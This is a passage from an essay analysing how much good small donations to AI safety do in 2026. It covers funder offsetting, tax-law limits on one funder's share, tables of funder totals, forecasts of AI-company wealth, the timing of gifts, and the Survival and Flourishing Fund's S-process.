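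The argument is much weaker if the funder has plenty of money but not enough people to spend it well, and this seems to be the situation in 2026. In a recruitment appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving reports that it closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding people to do needed work that no good applicant had proposed. If there is nobody to investigate the next grant, the $800 in the original example may stay in Good Ventures' account.

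If the $800 is never spent, r is 0 and the $1,000 gift is worth only $200. That is probably too pessimistic, because Moskovitz and Tuna want to give away most of their wealth while they are alive, so the $800 should eventually go to something. Staff can also add $800 to a grant they have already investigated without much extra work. But money that arrives later may come after the most important decisions about AI, and topping up a group that already has enough to carry out its plans may do little good. If r is 0.4, the gift is worth $520.

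But the shortage may also lower d, because busy staff are less likely to adjust a grant to account for every other donation. Small donors have most reason to worry about groups that submit a full budget and ask a single funder to cover whatever is left.

Even if r is exactly 1, Todd concludes only that a small donor does about as much good per dollar as the large funder does with its last dollar. As the funder spends more, that last dollar may do less good. Something like this has happened in global health, where Coefficient Giving recently gave GiveWell $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes the funder as accepting that extra money for GiveWell's grants would do less good than in the past couple of years, and that giving elsewhere would be, to some degree, "perfectly rational" for donors. A GiveWell employee commenting on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* warned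 people not to assume they knew how much more GiveWell could use. The same caution makes sense for AI safety, where the effect of the last dollar is harder to measure.

### Gifts that a large funder won't offset

*A case for donating to AI risk reduction* challenges the belief that donations in this area only replace money that major donors would have given. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, mentions that several senior colleagues had argued with them about it. The post lists four kinds of work where even a small gift can add something: work that would suffer from having a major funder as its only or main backer, work that major funders can't find or assess in time, work where the law limits the size of donations, and work that major funders have decided not to support.

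Good Ventures has ruled out funding some of this work for reasons mostly unrelated to its usefulness. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for the foundation. If Good Ventures would never have funded a group, it has no grant to reduce, so d is zero unless another funder reacts.

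*It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists other gaps. Probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had also decided that most work on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, wasn't promising enough to fund. The post notes that some of this could be wrong.

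Avoiding displacement isn't worthwhile for its own sake. Suppose a donor is choosing between a group whose funder will offset the whole gift and a group that no large funder supports. If r is 1, a $1,000 gift to the first group is worth $1,000. If a dollar does half as much good at the second group, the same gift there is worth $500, even though all of it is new money. Large funders turn down many projects because they think the projects are bad, and a donor who looks only for neglected projects will find a lot of these. The case for giving to a group that Good Ventures won't fund is strongest when the donor knows why it won't and the reason is unrelated to the quality of the work.

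Timing can also prevent displacement. Someone may need $3,000 to get to a conference next week, or to cover a month's rent while changing careers. A foundation can't process an application that quickly, but a friend or colleague could give the money in time. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* argues that people who work in AI safety are especially likely to hear about these opportunities and be able to judge them. A commenter worried about people funding those they work and socialise with, and the author agreed that donors should count this heavily against a gift. These opportunities may also be getting rarer, since Coefficient Giving says it now makes decisions faster.

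### Independence and limits on one funder's share

Some groups want to depend less on a dominant donor. A policy group that gets nearly all its money from one foundation may find it harder to persuade politicians that its views are its own, and may hesitate to say things the foundation dislikes. The Emerging Challenges Fund gave over half its 2024 grant money to civil society groups that had been invited to help draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. It wanted these groups to be credibly independent of any single interest.

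A single small gift does very little to make a group independent. Other donors would have to give about $21.7 million more, or 21,700 gifts of $1,000, to reduce Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's listed donations from 96% to two thirds. One such gift would lower the share by about 0.002 percentage points. It could still be worthwhile per dollar if independence is valuable enough, but a foundation giving $1 million would provide the same benefit per dollar, probably with less work for the organisation.

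A small gift has a bigger effect when an organisation sets a firm limit on how much of its income can come from one funder. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If an organisation won't take more than half its income from Good Ventures, then $1 from someone else allows Good Ventures to give about $1 more. This works like a match, with d equal to −1, so a $1,000 gift is worth $1,000 × (2 − r), or $1,600 if r is 0.4. A matched gift is worth more if a busy funder would otherwise have left its money idle, whereas a gift that the funder offsets is worth less if the money it saves sits idle.

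The match happens only if the limit is what stops Good Ventures from giving more. If the organisation is already well below the limit, or Good Ventures wouldn't give more anyway, the extra $1 brings in no more money from Good Ventures. Some grantees have no such limit. Karnofsky has said that Open Philanthropy was nervous about providing more than half of a group's money but often did so, and sometimes provided 95%.

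### The public support test

US tax law sets a similar limit. Most 501(c)(3) research and policy groups want to count as public charities, because private foundations face stricter rules, including a near-total ban on lobbying. A group that relies on donations usually qualifies by showing that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the group's total support over that period.

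Suppose a charity received $10 million over five years, with $9 million from one private foundation and $1 million from hundreds of small donors. The 2% cap is $200,000. All the small gifts count, because each is below the cap, but only $200,000 of the foundation's money does. Public support is therefore $1.2 million, or 12%, far short of a third. To pass with the same total, the charity would need about $3.13 million from small donors.

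For a charity at this limit, each extra $1,000 from small donors lets the foundation give about $2,190 more, a better ratio than most matching campaigns offer.

Few donors are likely to get this ratio, because the test has several exceptions. Money from governments and other public charities generally counts in full, however large the grant. This includes grants from most pooled funds and usually from donor-advised funds, since the charity that runs the account is the legal donor. Epoch marks three of its large gifts, worth $1.1 million together, as coming from donor-advised funds. If the $9 million in the example had come from one, the charity would have passed easily. New charities don't have to pass during their first five years, and a charity can exclude some unusually large and unexpected grants from the calculation.

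Under an easier version of the test, a charity with at least 10% public support can qualify if it shows that it actively seeks broad support and meets other conditions, such as having a board that represents the public. The charity in the example has 12%, so it might pass. Only a charity close to failing the test gains much from small gifts in this way, and its finance staff will know whether it is close.

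### Two to five times as cost-effective

Coefficient Giving made the most encouraging claim for outside donors in its October 2025 essay. It said it could typically recommend to other funders AI safety grants that it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If this were also true of small gifts, a well-chosen $1,000 would do as much good as $2,000 to $5,000 in marginal grants from Good Ventures.

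The essay doesn't give the method or name the grants behind these numbers. Coefficient Giving's staff judge both sides of the comparison, and the essay is an appeal for new funders. But they know more about these grants than almost anyone else, so their estimate is still some evidence. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* gives a less optimistic estimate, a guess that groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund faced a funding bar (the lowest value per dollar a funder will accept) 1.5 to 3 times higher in one recent grant round.

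Part of the advantage arises because Coefficient Giving compares opportunities good enough to recommend with the least valuable grants that Good Ventures makes. Good Ventures' best grants would also beat its least valuable ones, perhaps by a similar factor. A new donor can do better than those least valuable grants, but only by finding one of the good opportunities.

The essay gives four reasons why outside money is so useful, but they don't all apply equally to small donors. The first, that Good Ventures won't fund some excellent work, applies to a gift of any size if the donor can tell which work is excellent.

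The second reason is that organisations need a wider range of funders. Where there is a limit on one funder's share of an organisation's funding, a $1,000 gift from someone else helps the organisation stay within it as much as each $1,000 of a larger gift does. But the essay also discusses funders whose identity helps, such as a recognisably conservative donor backing a conservative group. An unknown small donor can't help much in this way, although thousands of local supporters together might have a similar effect.

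The third reason is that independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad that a separate fund had already been supporting that work. A small donor can also bet independently, but rarely has time to find out where a team of professionals has gone wrong. The fourth reason, that the whole field needs more money, doesn't explain the 2 to 5 times figure at all, because that need makes Good Ventures' grants more valuable as well.

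Small donors give far less than Coefficient Giving's minimum for partners, so they don't get its list of recommended grants. They can look for similar work themselves or give to a pooled fund whose managers look for it. A donor who gives to a group that Good Ventures already supports has no reason to expect the higher figure, unless the group has a binding limit on Good Ventures' share.

The claim also predates Coefficient Giving's planned expansion to $1 billion. If Good Ventures' last dollar now does less good, outside grants could look even better by comparison without having improved. If that dollar does 35% as much good as before, as in the earlier logarithmic example, a grant three times as good as that dollar would do only about 5% more good per dollar than a marginal grant did before the expansion.

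## Funding records: how much money there is and who gives it

Coefficient Giving has increased its AI funding faster than its leaders expected. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, including $352 million in August alone. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes up so much of its grantmakers' time.

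Most other funders are growing too. These are Coefficient Giving's own figures, with estimates from Manifund for everyone else:

| Funder | Whose money it gives | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's | $351M | $1,000M+ |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own, from a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
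| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's own | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | Unknown | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's, plus Moskovitz's in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's | $10M | $20M |
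| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | Almost none | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Mostly Jan Beckers's, a German investor | Unknown | $10M |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Its donors and its predecessor's | $1.2M | $4M |
| Total | | about $510M | about $1,850M |

Some of the 2026 figures are uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Its definition of resilience also includes AI's effects on young people and defences against biological threats, so some of the money may go to work that few people would call AI safety.

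The growth doesn't depend on these guesses. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing, and Longview and Macroscopic gave the same amounts as in 2025, the 2026 total would still be about $1.4 billion, more than two and a half times the 2025 figure.

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from about 69% to about 54%, but funding is less varied than this suggests because some of the other money also comes from Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving. Of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Moskovitz is also one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. Manifund's database of past grants covers more than 800 funders, but a handful of people supply most of the money.

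### Why the totals disagree

Manifund's own figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is $409 million. This is the total of the grants listed on Coefficient Giving's website under its fund for AI ($324 million) and a fund for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The total is too high in one respect, because the second fund presumably pays for some work that has little to do with AI.

The figure is also too low, because the public list is incomplete. The AI fund's $324 million is less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed to technical safety, security and field-building. The list shows 189 grants from that fund in 2025, but according to the chief executive's letter there were more than 200 for technical safety alone.

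The gap is much larger for 2026. In autumn the two funds together listed about $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient Giving had committed in August. Manifund noticed three missing grants, which total more than $240 million: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Anyone relying on the public list alone would think that Coefficient Giving was cutting back rather than expanding.

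Funders spread some commitments over several years. Redwood will receive its grant over two years. Coefficient Giving's renewal for Epoch AI is $68 million over three years, and the $22.7 million that Epoch lists for October 2026 is a third of that. Organisations' budgets have therefore grown more slowly than the commitments, and some of the 2026 money will pay salaries in 2028.

Double counting adds little to the total. When BlueDot Impact, a charity that trains people for AI safety work, gives away money it received from Coefficient Giving, the same dollars appear in two rows of the table. Two other overlaps arise because the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and because the Long-Term Future Fund, the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if every dollar BlueDot gives came from another funder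 in the table, the three overlaps would total about $16 million, or less than 1% of the 2026 total.

About $2.8 million of the $7 million that moved through Manifund by November 2026 came from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so Manifund's total is a poor guide to how much ordinary donors give there.

### What small donors give

The clearest record of small donations comes from Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which stopped taking new donations in 2026. *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025) reported $1.5 million from 2,171 donors that year, or about $690 each. The typical donor probably gave less, since a few large gifts can raise an average a lot. Longview published the figure in November, before the usual year-end rush of gifts, and the fund covered several risks besides AI.

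Even if all $1.5 million had gone to AI safety, it would have been about 0.3% of the $510 million. The fund, which received donations through Giving What We Can, has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. Coefficient Giving now commits that much to AI safety in a little over a day.

Other individual donors also gave in 2025. MIRI's fundraiser brought in $1.8 million, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $1.2 million, and donors on Manifund gave about $4.2 million, excluding the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Together with the Emerging Challenges Fund, that makes about $8.7 million, or 1.7% of the field's funding. This total includes many gifts well above $10,000 but leaves out gifts made directly to most organisations, so small donors' true share could be higher or lower. I would be surprised if it were above 3%. If these donors gave the same amount in 2026, their share would fall to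 about 0.5%.

Small donors' share of funding doesn't show whether a particular small donation matters, because it describes all small donors together. Someone deciding whether to give $690 needs to know what that $690 will do. Unless Apart Research's costs have changed, $1,000 still pays for nine hours of its budget, as it did before Coefficient Giving's expansion. The usefulness of those hours may have changed, as may the chance that somebody else would have paid for them, but the share doesn't measure either.

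The $1.5 million is a 0.3% share however it is spent, but its effect depends on what other funders do. If it paid for 50 pilot projects at $30,000 each that no other funder would have supported, the field would have 50 more projects. If it went to organisations whose main funder then reduced its own grants by the same amount, those organisations would gain nothing directly.

A high share of income from small donors can also make them seem more important than they are. A group might get 90% of its income from small donors because large funders looked at its work and decided it was poor.

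For a small donor, how large donors' money reaches people matters more than how much of it there is. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, nearly all of them that year. It takes five days on average to decide on one, so someone who needs $3,000 for a conference may no longer have to rely on a friend, although the timing would still be tight if they needed the money by next week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets about 40 people approve quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began.

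Many small projects still go without money. In July 2026, an experiment called grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million from a single donor among 33 projects. It had received 581 applications, and its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, so at least 58 projects that a reviewer liked got nothing in that round. At the round's average grant of about $30,000, funding those 58 would have cost roughly $1.8 million. Some may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer who endorses a project may still think it less valuable than Coefficient Giving's last grant. But about 2,600 donors giving $690 each would cover the $1.8 million, so small donors could fill gaps of this size if they could find the good projects.

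### Forecasts of new money

The 2026 figures include very little of the wealth that AI companies have created. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, argued in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars would soon be available for charity. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion in May. Anthropic's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company was matching its employees' donations generously.

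Smith estimates the new charitable assets at $370 billion. If the owners spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year to all causes. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) reports that her upper estimate was $100 billion a year and argues that the real figure will be much lower.

Nobody knows how much of this would go to AI safety. Some rough combinations, starting from $370 billion in assets, show how wide the range is:

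| Share of assets spent each year | All causes | If 2% goes to AI safety | If 5% does | If 10% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $4.4B | $89M | $222M | $444M |
| 5% | $18.5B | $370M | $925M | $1.85B |
| 10% | $37B | $740M | $1.85B | $3.7B |

The lowest figure would barely be noticeable in a field that expects about $1.85 billion in 2026, whereas the highest would triple its funding.

The 1.2% comes from Nick Allardice, who runs the anti-poverty charity GiveDirectly. Geneva Global quotes him as saying that the ultra-wealthy usually give away about that share of their assets each year. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could think of only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent 10% or more. The political theorist Rob Reich put the rate at 1% to 1.5% in *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk.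 He said it had stayed roughly flat through earlier waves of wealth despite very public efforts to raise it.

Reich also worries about donor-advised funds. Donors get the full tax benefit when they put money into one, but no law says when the money must reach a working charity, and the company holding it earns fees in the meantime. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted 15% to 20% as the industry's figure, but pointed out that the industry doesn't publish results for individual funds. An average of 20% could mean that some donors empty their accounts quickly while others leave them untouched for decades.

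A base rate of 1.2% seems too low here. It applies to everything rich people own, including wealth they never meant to give away, while Ransohoff counted money that already belongs to a foundation or that its owners have promised to charity. Private foundations have to pay out 5% a year, and Berger suspects that this rule will eventually apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is technically a public charity. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5% of its $220 billion, and the owners of the other $150 billion gave 1.2%, the total would be $12.8 billion a year, about a third of Ransohoff's lower estimate.

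The OpenAI Foundation hasn't come close to 5% yet. By late September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, about 0.1% of the value of its stake. Its goal of $1 billion within a year would be about 0.5%, and that figure includes grants approved but not yet paid. The foundation is a new grantmaker and may speed up, but its record so far supports the sceptics.

Moskovitz and Tuna are a more encouraging precedent. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. A little over $200 million of that came from other donors, leaving roughly $800 million from Good Ventures. Moskovitz's fortune was about $10 billion, judging from a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, so Good Ventures gave roughly 8% of it in one year. The true share is probably lower, because the foundation may hold money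 not counted in the $10 billion. Still, Moskovitz and Tuna are the donors closest in outlook to many people at Anthropic, and they give at several times the usual rate.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna took years to reach their current level of giving. They set up Good Ventures in 2011, and Coefficient Giving, which they fund, had its biggest year so far in 2025, up more than 50% on 2024. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, partly because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually, but for AI safety it matters a lot whether they do so in 2027 or 2037.

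People who expect transformative AI soon have a reason to give quickly that Rockefeller and Carnegie lacked. If the next few years will decide whether the technology is safe, money given to AI safety in 2040 will be too late. Reich, who is generally critical of large-scale philanthropy, accepts that the forecasts could therefore be too low, provided the new donors act on their stated beliefs.

### The Anthropic share sale

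Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways this wealth could reach charities.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the sale, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, but has not announced a timetable for spending it. About half the staff have pledged shares to charity. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer staff. One estimate, made when the share price was $95, put the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

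KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Each $1 change in the share price now changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, more than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and below $83 on 25 November, then recovered to $91.88 two days later.

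At $83 a share, the three channels together come to about $250 billion. Adding the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion brings the total to about $470 billion, so Ransohoff's $370 billion now looks low as an estimate of assets. The sceptics mostly questioned how quickly people would spend the money, and the share sale hasn't settled that.

Most Anthropic employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Most of the founders' shares are restricted for up to a year from 18 November 2026, although some could become free after about six months. The company's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the pledges aren't legally binding. The founders haven't decided how much to give, when, or to whom.

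Anthropic's seven founders have already sold shares worth $1.96 billion in the offering, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026). *Elon Musk didn't sell a single share in SpaceX's record $85.7B IPO* (Bourgi, 2026) points out that this was only about 1.4% of their holdings. Eighty per cent of the proceeds would be nearly $1.6 billion before fees and taxes, enough by itself to change AI safety funding. Neither report mentions any plan to donate the money.

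Payments have been tiny by comparison. In November, Anthropic promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to four recipients, including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. Apart from those for political advocacy, none of the company gifts Canelakes lists goes to the kind of organisation that small donors to AI safety support.

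When more money comes, it won't reach every part of the field. According to Transformer, METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and is even stricter in practice. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Transformer expects groups that test models or research alignment to do well, and thinks that MIRI and PauseAI, which want to halt the race to superintelligence, are unlikely to get much. KSL also describes interest in animal welfare and global health, and quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that at least one co-founder will donate to a government savings scheme for children.

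### Giving now or giving later

In December 2025, when the share sale was only a possibility, Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio argued that the prospect of this money was a reason to give sooner. Transformer credits him with starting much of the discussion. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 who could give it all now or half each year.

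The donor is deciding when to give the second $100,000. Giving it now would raise the charity's income for the year by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, while waiting would raise next year's income by only 1%, from $10 million to $10.1 million. On the logarithmic curve used earlier, the money does almost nine times as much good if given now.

Giving the whole $200,000 at once is the better bet as long as the chance of the $10 million arriving in the second year is above roughly 10%. If other donors give only $1 million that year too, splitting the money would have been better, but only slightly, because two years at $1.1 million are worth little more than one at $1.2 million and one at $1 million. On the same curve, the loss from giving everything at once in that case is about a ninth of the gain if the $10 million arrives.

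Kaufman's other reason was that organisations take time to grow. A charity that spends this year hiring a manager and testing a programme can make good use of $10 million next year, while one that starts preparing only when the money arrives may waste much of it. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave the same reason for expanding before new donors appear. It also thinks money is worth more to organisations now than it will be in two years.

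Growing early is risky if the later money never comes. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its Future Fund promised grants to many groups, and some of them relied on money that never arrived or that they had to return. Transformer reports Kaufman's view that money from Anthropic's staff would be safer in one way, because nobody could reclaim their donations if the company failed. But a charity that had hired ten people because it expected more donations would still have to pay them if those donations never came. Donors who give early can reduce this risk by paying for work that would be worth doing even if the group never grew.

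The ordinary case for waiting is that savings earn a return. If the field receives F₀ this year and F₁ next year, and the donor can invest at a rate r, the logarithmic model makes a dollar worth k/F₀ now and (1 + r)k/F₁ next year. Giving now is better when:

F₁/F₀ > 1 + r

A donor who can earn a 7% return should give now if they expect the field's funding to grow by more than 7%, and should otherwise wait. This is true however high funding already is. A donor who thinks $1.85 billion is far more than the field can use well should still give now rather than next year if waiting would do less good, or else give to another cause.

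Waiting also lets a donor learn more. By late 2027 it should be clearer whether Anthropic's employees give to AI safety, which gaps they leave, and whether the Transformative AI Fund's new team is good. When organisations are struggling to hire, it may be better to save the money until they have staff to use it. These are good reasons to think a dollar might become more valuable, but the formula leaves them out because it treats k as fixed.

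But the formula also leaves out the risk of being too late. If there is a 10% chance that the most important decisions about AI will come before the saved money can help, that risk alone cancels out a 7% return. Small donors can also lose interest or find other uses for their savings, as Reich fears rich ones will.

Kaufman was right that funding would rise. The field's expected total for 2026 is about three and a half times that of 2025, so on the logarithmic curve a dollar given in December 2025 did about three and a half times as much good as one given a year later. But almost none of the increase came from Anthropic's staff. About half came from Coefficient Giving, which was partly preparing for the donations expected from them. This weakens any plan to give before the big money arrives, because large funders can see it coming too, and when they spend early they use up some of the opportunities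 that made early gifts valuable.

Someone deciding in December 2026 has to guess how funding will change in 2027. If new AI wealth adds $222 million to the field that year and everything else stays the same, funding would grow by 12%, and giving now would be only slightly better than investing at 7%. If it adds $1.85 billion, funding would double and giving now would be nearly twice as good as investing. Funding could also fall. Coefficient Giving has made several large grants that last two or three years, and its new commitments might drop if it doesn't need to renew them in 2027. The formula would then favour waiting, but that would be partly misleading because the organisations would still be receiving payments from the earlier grants.

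The case for giving early differs between groups. It is probably too late to give early to Redwood or Epoch, which already have large grants covering the next few years. METR may well need donations, but it limits money from people at AI companies, so donors have less reason to give before Anthropic's staff can. PauseAI is in a similar position if Transformer is right about who will receive the staff's money.

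An early gift makes most sense for a group that is too new to have a large funder but might attract one in 2027. The restrictions on employees' shares could last until mid-May, about five months after a December 2026 gift. Five months is long enough for two or three people to run a pilot and write up the results, but not for a group that still has to recruit its founders. BlueDot and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants are looking for the same groups, so a donor should ask the founders whether they have applied there and what they would do this winter if they were turned down.

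## How funders and evaluators judge the need for more money

A group's founders know best how they would use another $10,000, but they also have an interest in getting it, so funders and evaluators check what the group says against its accounts and plans. They usually start with the budget gap, which is next year's planned costs minus the income the group expects and the savings it is willing to spend. A group can widen this gap by writing a bigger plan, so a careful funder also asks what more money would buy, how large a reserve the group wants, what other funders intend to do, and whether the group could hire the people in its plan.

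### One budget in three tranches

Lantern, an invented research group, has six staff and tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its current work will cost $1.2 million next year, or $100,000 a month. It has $500,000 in the bank and wants to keep $300,000 of that, three months' costs, in reserve. A foundation has promised $700,000, so Lantern has $900,000 to spend and a funding gap of $300,000.

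Lantern would also like to grow, and its appeal asks for $1.3 million. A funder might split this into three tranches, or blocks of money, and guess how much good a dollar does in each:

| Tranche | What it buys | Good done per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| First $300,000 | Two researchers keep their jobs and their experiments continue | 1 |
| Next $400,000 | Two new researchers and their computing | 0.7 |
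| Last $600,000 | Four more researchers | 0.5 |

Lantern may struggle to spend the last $600,000. It has one manager, who can train two new people at a time, and its last vacancy took five months to fill. If it spent a quarter of the money during the year, each dollar given would do about 0.13 times (0.5 × 0.25) as much good that year as a dollar in the first tranche. The rest would stay in the bank and might be useful later.

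On these guesses, Lantern has room for about $700,000, a little over half of what it asks for. A stricter funder could consider the fall from 1 to 0.7 too large and stop at $300,000, so room for more funding depends partly on the funder's cutoff.

The size of the reserve also affects the funding gap. If Lantern's trustees decided to hold six months' costs instead of three, the gap would double to $600,000 without any change in the research. A bigger reserve protects jobs when a grant comes late, but it probably does less good than paying two researchers who would otherwise leave.

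Suppose the foundation has an 80% chance of adding another $300,000, whatever individuals give. A small donor's $1,000 goes towards the new researchers if the foundation adds the money, and towards keeping the current ones if it doesn't. The expected good per dollar is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76, so the gift does as much good as $760 spent on Lantern's most urgent work. If other donors have already given $700,000, the same gift goes into the last tranche and does far less. A donor can't tell which tranche they are paying for without some idea of what others will give.

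Large funders also influence groups' spending plans. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging the groups it supports to think about how they could spend more, for example on computing and higher salaries. A group with a large budget gap in 2026 may be short of money, or it may have written a more ambitious plan because its main funder asked for one.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund compares tranches across many organisations using a formal "S-process" (the S stands for simulation). Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read the applications. For each organisation, they draw a curve based on how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars would be useful at all, and how quickly the value falls in between. The funder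 draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of curves to calculate how much each organisation gets.

A simplified round shows how this works. Ana and Ben each direct $200,000 of a funder's money, and they score each $100,000 that an organisation might receive:

| | Lab (first, second, third $100,000) | Institute (first, second) | Course (first, second) |
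|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scores | 10, 6, 5 | 8, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ben's scores | 9, 5, 4 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |

Ana and Ben take turns making grants of $100,000. Ana gives first to the lab, which she scores at 10. Ben would also have given the lab its first grant, but he scores a second at only 5, so he gives to the course instead. Ana then gives to the institute (8) rather than to the lab again (6). Ben gives the lab its second grant (5) rather than giving more to the course (3). The lab gets $200,000, and the institute and the course get $100,000 each.

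A committee that averaged the scores would have given the lab $300,000, the institute $100,000 and the course nothing. Under the S-process, an organisation needs only one enthusiastic recommender. This helps unusual projects that experts disagree about, but nobody stops Ben if he is wrong about the course.

The real results suggest plenty of disagreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in three panels in 2025, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant by panel. The three people on the "Freedom" panel recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, while the six on the main panel recommended only $12,000. For SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, the main panel recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom panel $77,000. These figures probably exaggerate the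 disagreement, because a recommender may give little to a group that somebody else has already funded, as Ben did when he passed over the lab.

The fund also uses a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. This simulated recommender directed about 10% of the money in 2025, including $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to FAR AI, a technical safety lab. It seems that many recommenders liked FAR AI but few put it at the top of their lists.

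Funding depends heavily on whom the funders trust. In 2026 the fund estimated that the Freedom panel would direct $2 million to $4 million, but according to Manifund it directed $31.2 million, almost half the main round. Organisations that appealed to the panel's few members did very well that year, whatever their budget gaps were.

### Where the next $5 million would go

The same scores can show where extra money should go. If Ana and Ben had another $100,000, they would both give it to the lab. After its 2025 round, the fund ran this exercise for an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million and published the answers for other donors to use. Five of the results in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) were:

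| Organisation | Its share of an extra $5M | Its share of an extra $15M |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| FAR AI | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| MATS | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| Metaculus | $90,000 | $100,000 |

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, would have received $90,000 of the first $5 million and only $10,000 of the next $10 million. The recommenders apparently thought Metaculus was close to having enough. METR's share would have grown more than fivefold, so the recommenders saw many more useful things METR could do.

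This list is unusually informative for a small donor because it estimates where more money would still have been useful after the grants. Most funders publish what they gave, which shows where money was useful before the grant. But the $15 million column is partly guesswork, because Tallinn had only worked out how far he trusted each recommender for the first $5 million, and the fund extrapolated the rest. The list also describes 2025, before Coefficient Giving's expansion, so a donor should check with an organisation before relying on its figure.

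### What Lightcone Commons changes

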